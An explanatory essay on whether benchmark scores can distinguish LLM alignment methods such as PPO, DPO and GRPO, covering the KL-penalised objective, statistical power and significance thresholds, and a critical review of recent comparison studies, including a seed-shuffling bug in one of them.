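# Whether benchmark scores can tell alignment methods apart

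## Training stages, alignment methods and the smallest difference a benchmark can show

Developers train a large language model, which is a neural network, in stages. They first train it to predict ordinary text. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. An *alignment method* is any training procedure that comes after the imitation of example answers and uses preferences or rewards. It does not have to teach good values, so rewarding a model for correct arithmetic counts as an alignment method.

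Developers compare alignment methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When researchers train the same starting model with several methods, the scores are often nearly equal. One explanation is that earlier training stages have already determined most of what a score measures, so every method reaches the same limit, called a *performance ceiling*. There are also more mundane explanations, such as a test with too few questions to show a difference. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the methods do to a model and how much a test score varies by chance.

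### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The training procedure goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, raises the probability that the model gives to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, also produces the name, but adds only the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

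*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. The model that an alignment method starts from is its *starting checkpoint*. This is usually an SFT model, but it may also be a released model that its maker has already fine-tuned and aligned.

Imitation needs someone to write good answers. *Preference optimisation* needs only a judgement that one answer is better than another, which is often easier to collect. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from the SFT model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and σ(z) =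 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from their scores, then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward r of an answer y to a prompt x. The second penalizes the model in training, π, for drifting from π_ref, a frozen reference copy that is normally the starting checkpoint, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Without such a penalty, the model can drift to odd answers that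 the reward model no longer scores reliably.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm for this objective. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO deducts the drift penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward from the text so far. PPO uses the gap between the actual and predicted reward to calculate an *advantage* for each token, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. It also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a small fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the quantity PPO maximises.

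### What the KL penalty allows

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Lambert's derivation rewrites the objective as a divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible π is the reweighted reference:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

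Here π* is the optimal model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose that a starting checkpoint gives the right answer to a problem a probability of 1%, that the right answer earns a reward 1 higher than every other answer, and that β is 0.25. The right answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(4), about 54.6, from 0.01 to 0.546. The wrong answers' combined weight stays at 0.99, so the total is 1.536 and the right answer's new probability is 0.546/1.536, or about 36%. With the same reward and β, a right answer that starts at 10% ends at about 86%, one that starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.5%, and one that starts at zero stays at zero.

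The formula implies a ceiling on training set by *coverage*, meaning how much probability the model already gives to good answers. But it supports a ceiling less strongly than it appears to, because the limit depends on β and on the reference staying fixed, as well as on the checkpoint. At β = 0.1, the same 1% answer ends above 99%. If developers take the 36% model as the new reference and train again with β at 0.25, the answer's probability rises to about 97%. A language model's output layer also gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the practical equivalent of zero is an answer so improbable that no training run ever samples it.

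### DPO and GRPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to do away with both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model: r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward quantity is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a fixed set of comparisons:

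$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\bigl[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr]\right),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to minimise the average of this loss over all the comparisons. The score s_θ(x,y) is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. Each comparison contains a prompt x, the preferred answer y_w ("winner") and the rejected answer y_l ("loser"). π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns to answer y given prompt x. π_ref, β and σ have the same meanings as above.

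At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.53 with β at 0.25. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

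DPO and PPO thus have the same objective. Given the same preferences, the same reference model and perfect optimisation, they should produce the same model and score equally. Real training is imperfect, which could make their results differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the theory, points out that DPO satisfies the KL constraint only at the optimum, and that nothing keeps the model near the reference before then. It also presents a theorem that DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset, needs data covering the answers of every model it might become, whereas PPO, which generates its own answers during training, needs coverage only of the best model's answers. In theory, PPO should therefore do better than DPO when the preference data are narrow.

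Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a lighter relative of PPO. Researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training a value function, which is typically a network about as large as the language model itself. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer i is

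$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token of the answer receives this same advantage, and the update then proceeds with PPO's clipping. The reward can come from a reward model. It can also come from a program that checks whether the answer is right, in which case the procedure is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

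If a group of eight answers has two right ones, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Coverage matters here too, because the model learns only from answers it samples. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question. An answer with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in about 47% of such groups, and an answer with a probability of 0.01% in about 0.6%.

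DeepSeek's version of GRPO keeps a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04. Many later versions drop it, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which teaches models to call tools while solving mathematics problems. The formula for the optimum with a KL penalty does not apply to these methods. Raheja and Pochhi give the optimum without a penalty, which puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, whatever its probability was before. In practice, sampling still limits what a method can find. But an update that reinforces one answer changes parameters that all answers share, so it can raise the probability of an answer the model has never produced. The algebra does not settle whether these methods have a ceiling, so this has to be tested by experiment.

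### Early statements of the ceiling idea

Two documents from the spring of 2023 popularized the idea, but the models in them are now several generations old.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. Scores on single exams changed much more, but the gains and losses offset each other in the average. For example, AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

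The same training clearly changed other test results. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true statements over attractive falsehoods, improved greatly after RLHF. The model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, got worse. The exam average therefore supports a claim about exam knowledge, but not the claim that RLHF has no effect a test can detect. It also compares a model trained with RLHF to one without it, so it can't show whether two alignment methods would differ.

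In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name *superficial alignment hypothesis* to the idea that a model picks up nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment adds the style and format for talking to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Of these examples, 750 came from community websites and other people's writing, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

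This is strong evidence that a little data can produce a model that converses well, but thin evidence for a ceiling, because the rival systems came from different base models. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding an alignment method to LIMA itself would improve it. GPT-4 also won most of the comparisons that were not ties. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a similar objection to the early work, which it says showed that light methods can align a model to some degree but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

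Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat tests, but that harder abilities improve with much more training. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version kept most of the pretraining but changed the later training, and its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The first version's later training had therefore not reached whatever limit the base model set. Lambert accepts a milder claim, which he calls elicitation, that the base model determines most of the potential and later training draws it out. He expects this to hold only when the later training is light, and to fail for frontier models whose developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

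Part of the disagreement is over words such as "knowledge". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such words with something measurable. They define a task's complexity for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain training examples, small adjustments to the weights, or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs and used the length of the shortest one they found as an upper bound. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with three open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

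They also compared checkpoints from different training stages. Strong scores first become achievable after pretraining, but getting them from a base model can take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later stages, the same scores need programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Pretraining may therefore determine which scores are achievable, while later training makes them much easier to achieve. A benchmark score does not separate these two contributions because it measures only whether the model achieved the result.

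### Kinds of benchmark

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of method. Differences between methods are likely to show first on a *trained-task* benchmark, which holds new questions of the kind used in alignment training. The DeepSeek team used GRPO to train a model on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K's test questions and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH's.

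*General* benchmarks sample broad knowledge or reasoning. The usual example is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Specialised* benchmarks test one skill or behaviour outside the training task, such as writing code or resisting a common misconception. A test's label depends on the experiment. GSM8K is a trained-task benchmark after training on mathematics and a specialised one after training on politeness. Training can also improve scores on tests whose questions it did not include. DeepSeek's model improved from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test whose questions were not used in the reinforcement learning.

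*Judge-graded* benchmarks grade open-ended answers, for which there is no answer key. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard use a language model such as GPT-4 as an *LLM judge*, which scores an answer or picks the better of two. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, notes that these judges are biased, for example toward long answers.

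A score on any of these tests also depends on how the prompt is written. Lambert reports that changing only the prompt format can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. If a scoring program looks for a letter in brackets and the model writes out the correct answer in words, the program marks it wrong. Some of a method's gain on a benchmark may therefore come from teaching the model to answer in the expected format.

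### How large a difference has to be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the *standard error* measures by how much. For questions marked right or wrong it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

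where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions. At 50% accuracy the standard error is √(0.25/1,319), or about 1.4 percentage points. If two models score independently of each other, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, about 1.95 points. The customary threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, which chance exceeds 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The two models must therefore differ by about 3.8 points.

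Small tests are far worse at detecting differences. The AMC 12, one of the exams in the GPT-4 comparison, has 25 questions. GPT-4's score on it rose from 20% to 32%, which is three more right answers. The standard error of that difference is about 12 points, as large as the rise.

Significance tests limit false alarms, but a study also needs *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Higher power requires more questions. The number needed is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where δ is the true difference, V is the variance of the difference between the models on a single question, and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. For two independent models near 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 39,000 questions.

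A *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between two models' results question by question, needs fewer questions and only requires a record of each model's result on each one. Two models tend to get the same questions wrong, especially if they were trained from the same starting checkpoint. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute zero to the difference and add almost nothing to the noise, so V shrinks to roughly the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, V is about 0.1, and about 7,800 questions are enough.

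| True difference | Questions needed, models scored independently | Questions needed, paired, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 860 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 310 |

On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, pairing at this rate of disagreement lowers the significance threshold from 3.8 points to about 1.7. When a paper reports only two averages, readers have to use the larger threshold because they can't recover the pairing.

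Miller notes that grouped questions, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent questions, which raises the smallest difference a benchmark can detect. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results lowers the smallest detectable difference by removing some of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts it from 13.2 points to 7.5.

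All of this concerns two finished models. A claim about two *methods* needs more evidence, because repeating the training with the same method would produce a slightly different model. The *seed* of a training run is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the examples, and runs that differ only in their seeds end with different scores. If scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each method is run once, the difference between methods has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. The threshold is then 2.8 points even on a test with infinitely many questions. Five runs per method lower it to about 1.2 points, or somewhat more, because researchers must also estimate the seed variation from those few runs.

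Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a spurious winner. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, each tested at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one spurious winner is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons on 1,319 questions, with independent scoring, this raises the smallest significant difference from 3.8 points to about 5.9, so more real differences go undetected.

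Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal. If one method scores half a point above another, give or take 3.8, the data are consistent with anything from a 3.3-point deficit to a 4.3-point lead. To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to name a margin they consider negligible and then show that the whole interval lies inside it.

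### Four reasons for equal scores

Noise is the first explanation to consider when a benchmark fails to separate alignment methods. The methods may differ by a point or two when the benchmark can detect only differences of four points or more. If so, more questions, more seeds or a paired analysis will reveal the difference. Until then, the ranking of the methods will change from one run to the next.

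The benchmark may also be unrelated to the training data. There is no reason to expect two ways of learning from arithmetic problems to produce different scores on questions about law. A clear gap between methods on the trained task that disappears on other tests is a sign of this mismatch. Equal scores on those other tests then reflect how narrow the training was and provide little evidence of how good the methods are.

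A benchmark is *saturated* when most models score near the top, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The GPT-4 base model, for example, scored 98.3% on AP Biology before RLHF. Harder questions on the same subject would show a difference between alignment methods, if there is one.

Equal average scores alone cannot distinguish these four explanations. Only the last is a real ceiling, in which the starting checkpoint limits what any later training can reach. Evidence for it has to come from a test that is large enough, close to the training task and not saturated. If the ceiling is real, longer training and better tuning should not change the score on such a test, but a different starting checkpoint should. Researchers can also look for the limit directly by giving the starting checkpoint many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once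 (pass@k).

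## Eight methods and twenty DPO variants trained on the same mathematics problems

Researchers who introduce an alignment method usually test it on their own choice of model, data and benchmarks, so results are hard to compare across papers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove these differences by running every method in the same software, oxRL, with the same models and training problems, for a total of about 240 training runs.

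Li started with four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Li trained them further on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The preference methods learned from the model's own answers, while SFT imitated the benchmark's solutions. The training was light, since the shared settings work out to about 150 updates of eight problems each.

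Li compared eight methods. SFT served as a baseline. Three were versions of GRPO: the usual one, which Li calls SGRPO, and GSPO and CISPO, which work with whole answers rather than single tokens. The other four were DPO and three of its relatives. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a target, so it stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length:

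$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

### Scores at 1.5 billion parameters

The table gives percentages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its last column averages three general benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The GSM8K scores of the trained models are averages over three seeds.

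| Method | GSM8K | MATH | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.16 | not reported | 59.30 |
| GRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| IPO | 52.24 | not reported | 59.26 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 59.01 |
| Highest minus lowest, trained models | 19.33 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

On GSM8K the methods clearly differ. GRPO leads DPO by 8.9 points, more than twice the 3.8 points needed to tell two methods apart in a single comparison on 1,319 questions, and the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.6 points for both methods. On MATH, GRPO leads by 0.08 points, or four more correct answers out of 5,000.

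The 19.3-point spread depends on which methods it includes. Li leaves out GSPO, which scored 39.6%, and CISPO, whose training broke down and left the model at 5.2%. Without SimPO, the spread would be only 8.9 points. SimPO's settings may have lowered its score. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the preferred answer reaches the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's. Its tokens must then be about 148 times as probable on a geometric average, which is an extreme target for two answers by the same model.

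GRPO's lead over DPO also reflects more than the choice of loss. GRPO learned from new answers throughout training, whereas DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. GRPO also used 2.8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.33 for DPO. Li ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so the two methods had different objectives and there is no theoretical reason to expect equal results. Still, a user choosing between the two methods as Li ran them would have seen a real difference on this task, and their scores did not meet a shared upper limit.

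### Why the other scores hardly moved

None of the methods moved the general average by more than 0.29 points from the starting checkpoint's 59.30%. Li takes this as confirmation that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter outside the training distribution. But 150 updates on word problems are unlikely to change much how well a model resolves pronouns, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. The pattern is the same for the 7B model, with a spread of 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general benchmarks.

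MATH is a more interesting case because it tests a related skill. Near 27% accuracy, two models must differ by about 1.7 points on its 5,000 questions for the gap to stand out from noise, or by about 0.9 if researchers compare the models question by question and they disagree on 10% of questions. The scores all fall within half a point of each other, which is less than either threshold. Li remarks that SimPO rises from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, but its rank on MATH can't be distinguished from noise.

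The test is still large enough to rule out a lead like the one GRPO had on GSM8K. GRPO led by 8.9 points there, but its lead on MATH is 0.08 points, give or take 1.7. The reason for the difference is unclear because Li never measured the starting checkpoint on MATH. All the methods may have improved it equally, or none may have improved it at all. The scores are consistent with a ceiling, but also with training that was too brief and too easy to help with competition problems.

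Li's explanation is that GSM8K rewards well-formatted answers. Li scored most models with both *strict* matching, which requires the expected format, and *flexible* matching, which searches the text more loosely for an answer. At 1.5B, the two scores differ by at most 1.4 points for SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, so format doesn't explain the gaps between these five. Li reports no flexible score for the starting checkpoint or for GRPO, so we don't know how much of the rise from 31% to 58% came from learning the format.

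### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

The ranking reverses at 7B, where SimPO, the worst method at 1.5B, comes first and SFT comes last. All the scores below are GSM8K percentages. At 3B, the flexible scores come from Li's original runs, but some of the strict scores come from later reruns.

| Method | 0.5B strict | 1.5B strict | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
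| Starting checkpoint | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – | – |

Much of this reversal depends on the matching rule. With flexible matching at 7B, the spread shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7, and SimPO drops from first place to fourth of five, with its lead over SFT falling from 9.4 points to 0.7. SFT's decline depends less on the rule. It comes last under both, and with flexible matching it trails DPO by 4.7 points, more than the roughly 2.9 needed to tell two methods apart at this level of accuracy.

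SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, so flexible matching must reject some answers that strict matching accepts. Li does not define the two rules. Perhaps the flexible rule takes the last number in the text, and SimPO's model keeps writing numbers after its marked answer. If neither rule accepts wrong answers, a model's true accuracy is at least the higher of its two scores. By that measure, SimPO has 85.8% and DPO 85.0%, a difference far too small to be meaningful, and SimPO leads SFT by 5.5 points.

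At 3B, even whether training helped depends on the matching rule. SFT raised the strict-match score from 10.7% to 18.4%. But under flexible matching, the starting checkpoint solved 62.9% of the problems, and every trained version with a reported flexible score did about 19 to 22 points worse. Li correctly describes SFT as having narrowed the gap between the two scores, but most of the narrowing comes from a fall in the flexible score.

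This also weakens Li's case that model size caused the reversal. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights, and trained the smaller models in full. To check whether LoRA was responsible, Li repeated some of the 3B training with it. The scores barely changed, with SFT at 18.0% instead of 18.4% and SimPO at 6.9% either way. But these are strict scores from a model that usually failed to follow the required format, so they are weak evidence about LoRA's effect on mathematical accuracy. The test prompts also varied with model size, with no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B and 7B.

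The reversal is not evidence about GRPO, which Li did not run at 3B or 7B because of the compute it requires. Li compared DPO and GRPO only on the two smallest models. At 0.5B, DPO scored 1.5 points higher, which is well within the noise.

Li ranks the influences on the score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for learning from new answers instead of fixed pairs, and 1 for the loss function. The figure for model size mostly reflects differences between the starting checkpoints, which scored from 19.6% at 0.5B to 75.8% at 7B. This supports the view that earlier training matters more than the choice of method, at least on GSM8K. It does not show that earlier training limits how much a model can improve, because GRPO added 26.8 points to the 1.5B model. The figure for the loss function is hard to reconcile with the result for SimPO, which changes only the loss and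 scored more than 10 points below DPO at 1.5B.

### Twenty variants and a six-point threshold

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five runs each, and found that no variant significantly beat the original. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term, had the highest average at 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO's 49.8%. DPOP scored 3.9 points above DPO. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

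Li used Welch's *t*-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a standard error estimated from the variation between runs. With the Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, the significance level was 0.0026. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. For a variant that varied as much, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}\approx 1.44$$

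With so few runs, a difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to be significant at the 0.0026 level. ORPO's runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.60, which lowers the standard error to 1.05. But the test then depends almost entirely on five DPO runs, which raises the threshold to about 6 standard errors, or a gain of about 6.3 points for ORPO.

Given the reported spreads, the design had roughly a 1% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point, not the 80% that Li states. A true gain would have to be about 7.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Li equates 1 point with a standardised effect (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.8, but with a standard deviation of 2.27 it is 0.44. Detecting a 1-point gain would take around 150 runs of each variant.

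No variant therefore showed a gain of 6 points or more. Smaller gains remain possible, and there are hints of them in the *p*-values for ORPO (0.013) and DPOP (0.019). If no variant were better than DPO, 19 comparisons would produce about 0.2 gains with *p*-values below 0.02 on average, and Li found two. However, the two results are not independent evidence, because every variant was compared with the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every variant would look better than it was.

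There are also doubts about what Li tested. Each variant ran with its published default settings, and tuning each loss could change their ranking. Training went wrong for three variants. One of them, SPPO, ended with a loss of 84, whereas DPO's loss begins at 0.69. SPPO still scored 52.6%, higher than DPO, so a variant can score well on this test even if its preference training didn't work as intended. Li's project page, oxRL, also describes some variants differently from the paper. For example, ODPO is "Online DPO" in the paper but "Offset DPO", a different algorithm, on the page.

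### Seeds that changed nothing

After the first experiments, Li discovered a bug. In PyTorch, the library that runs the training, a component called DistributedSampler shuffles the training examples. It uses seed 0 unless the code passes it another, and the oxRL code never did. Every SFT or preference run therefore processed the examples in the same order and made the same updates, whatever its nominal seed. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds because Li had trained the same model three times. A reader would mistake the identical scores for evidence that the method is very stable.

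Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The methods kept the same order, but some scores changed considerably. DPO's average fell to 49.1%. SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and none of its three new runs reached the old score. KTO's runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%, a wider spread than the gap between DPO's and IPO's averages.

Li checked the larger models less and did not rerun the 7B experiments. Each 7B score therefore comes from one run, and SimPO's two-point lead over DPO by strict matching is below the threshold for comparing two single models. At 3B, only DPO had a second run, and its two scores were 16.45% and 12.43%. The first is identical to DPO's score from before the fix, and SimPO's score also stayed at 6.90%. These matches may be coincidences, but they leave some doubt about whether the new seeds took effect in those runs.

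The bug also makes the test of the variants difficult to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which suggests that the bug was still active. Identical training should produce identical models. Li also tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so identical models should get nearly identical scores. Yet the paper reports a spread of at least 0.6 points for all 20 methods, including 2.27 for DPO, which had scored 51.18% three times. The paper does not explain where this variation came from. The spread may not measure the effect of a new training run, which is what the *t*-test needs.

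Whether ORPO's gain is significant depends on DPO's standard deviation, which was 0.61 in the corrected reruns. If it had been that small in the test of the variants, a gain of less than 2 points would have been significant, and ORPO's 4.1-point gain would have been clearly so. IPO's three corrected runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO's between 48.2% and 49.6%, which suggests that at least one variant is better than DPO. This evidence is tentative, with three seeds and a difference of 3.2 points, but it does not support the claim that changing the loss improves the score by about a point.

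### A 31-point spread on MATH

Li's methods were almost equal on MATH after training on GSM8K. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) took their training problems from MATH itself in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, and the methods ended between 47% and 78%.

The paper is mainly a theory of how the methods behave during training. It centers on the margin, Δ = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)), which measures how much more probable the preferred answer is than the rejected one. Under DPO, the margin grows at a rate proportional to βσ(−βΔ). This rate shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps rising, roughly as (1/β) log(β²t) after training time t. Under IPO, the rate is τ − 2τ²Δ, where τ is a setting of the method, so the margin stops growing at 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1. In experiments on seven models, DPO's margins reached between 204 and 1,540, while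 IPO's stayed between 0.5 and 7.2.

Such large differences in margin do not necessarily produce differences in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. Their comparison on MATH varied the number of training problems and used Qwen3-8B, which solved 37% of the problems before training. RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them.

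| Method | 100 problems | 500 problems | 7,500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| RFT | 52% | 49% | 47% |

DPO finishes 30 points ahead of GRPO here, whereas in Li's study GRPO finished 8.9 points ahead of DPO. Both studies tested the methods on the kind of problem used in training, so the benchmark's distance from the training task can't explain the contradiction. The settings might explain it, since Xu and colleagues used LoRA, default settings for each method and a learning rate 20 times Li's, and they do not describe any tuning of GRPO.

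GRPO's scores fall from 70% to 48% as the training data grow, which suggests that something went wrong. Xu and colleagues blame groups in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, since these provide no training signal. If a model solves a problem with probability p and samples K answers, the chance of such a group is (1 − p)^K + p^K. With the paper's K of 8, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01. But such groups leave the model unchanged, so they can explain why GRPO would stop improving but not why its score would fall by 22 points.

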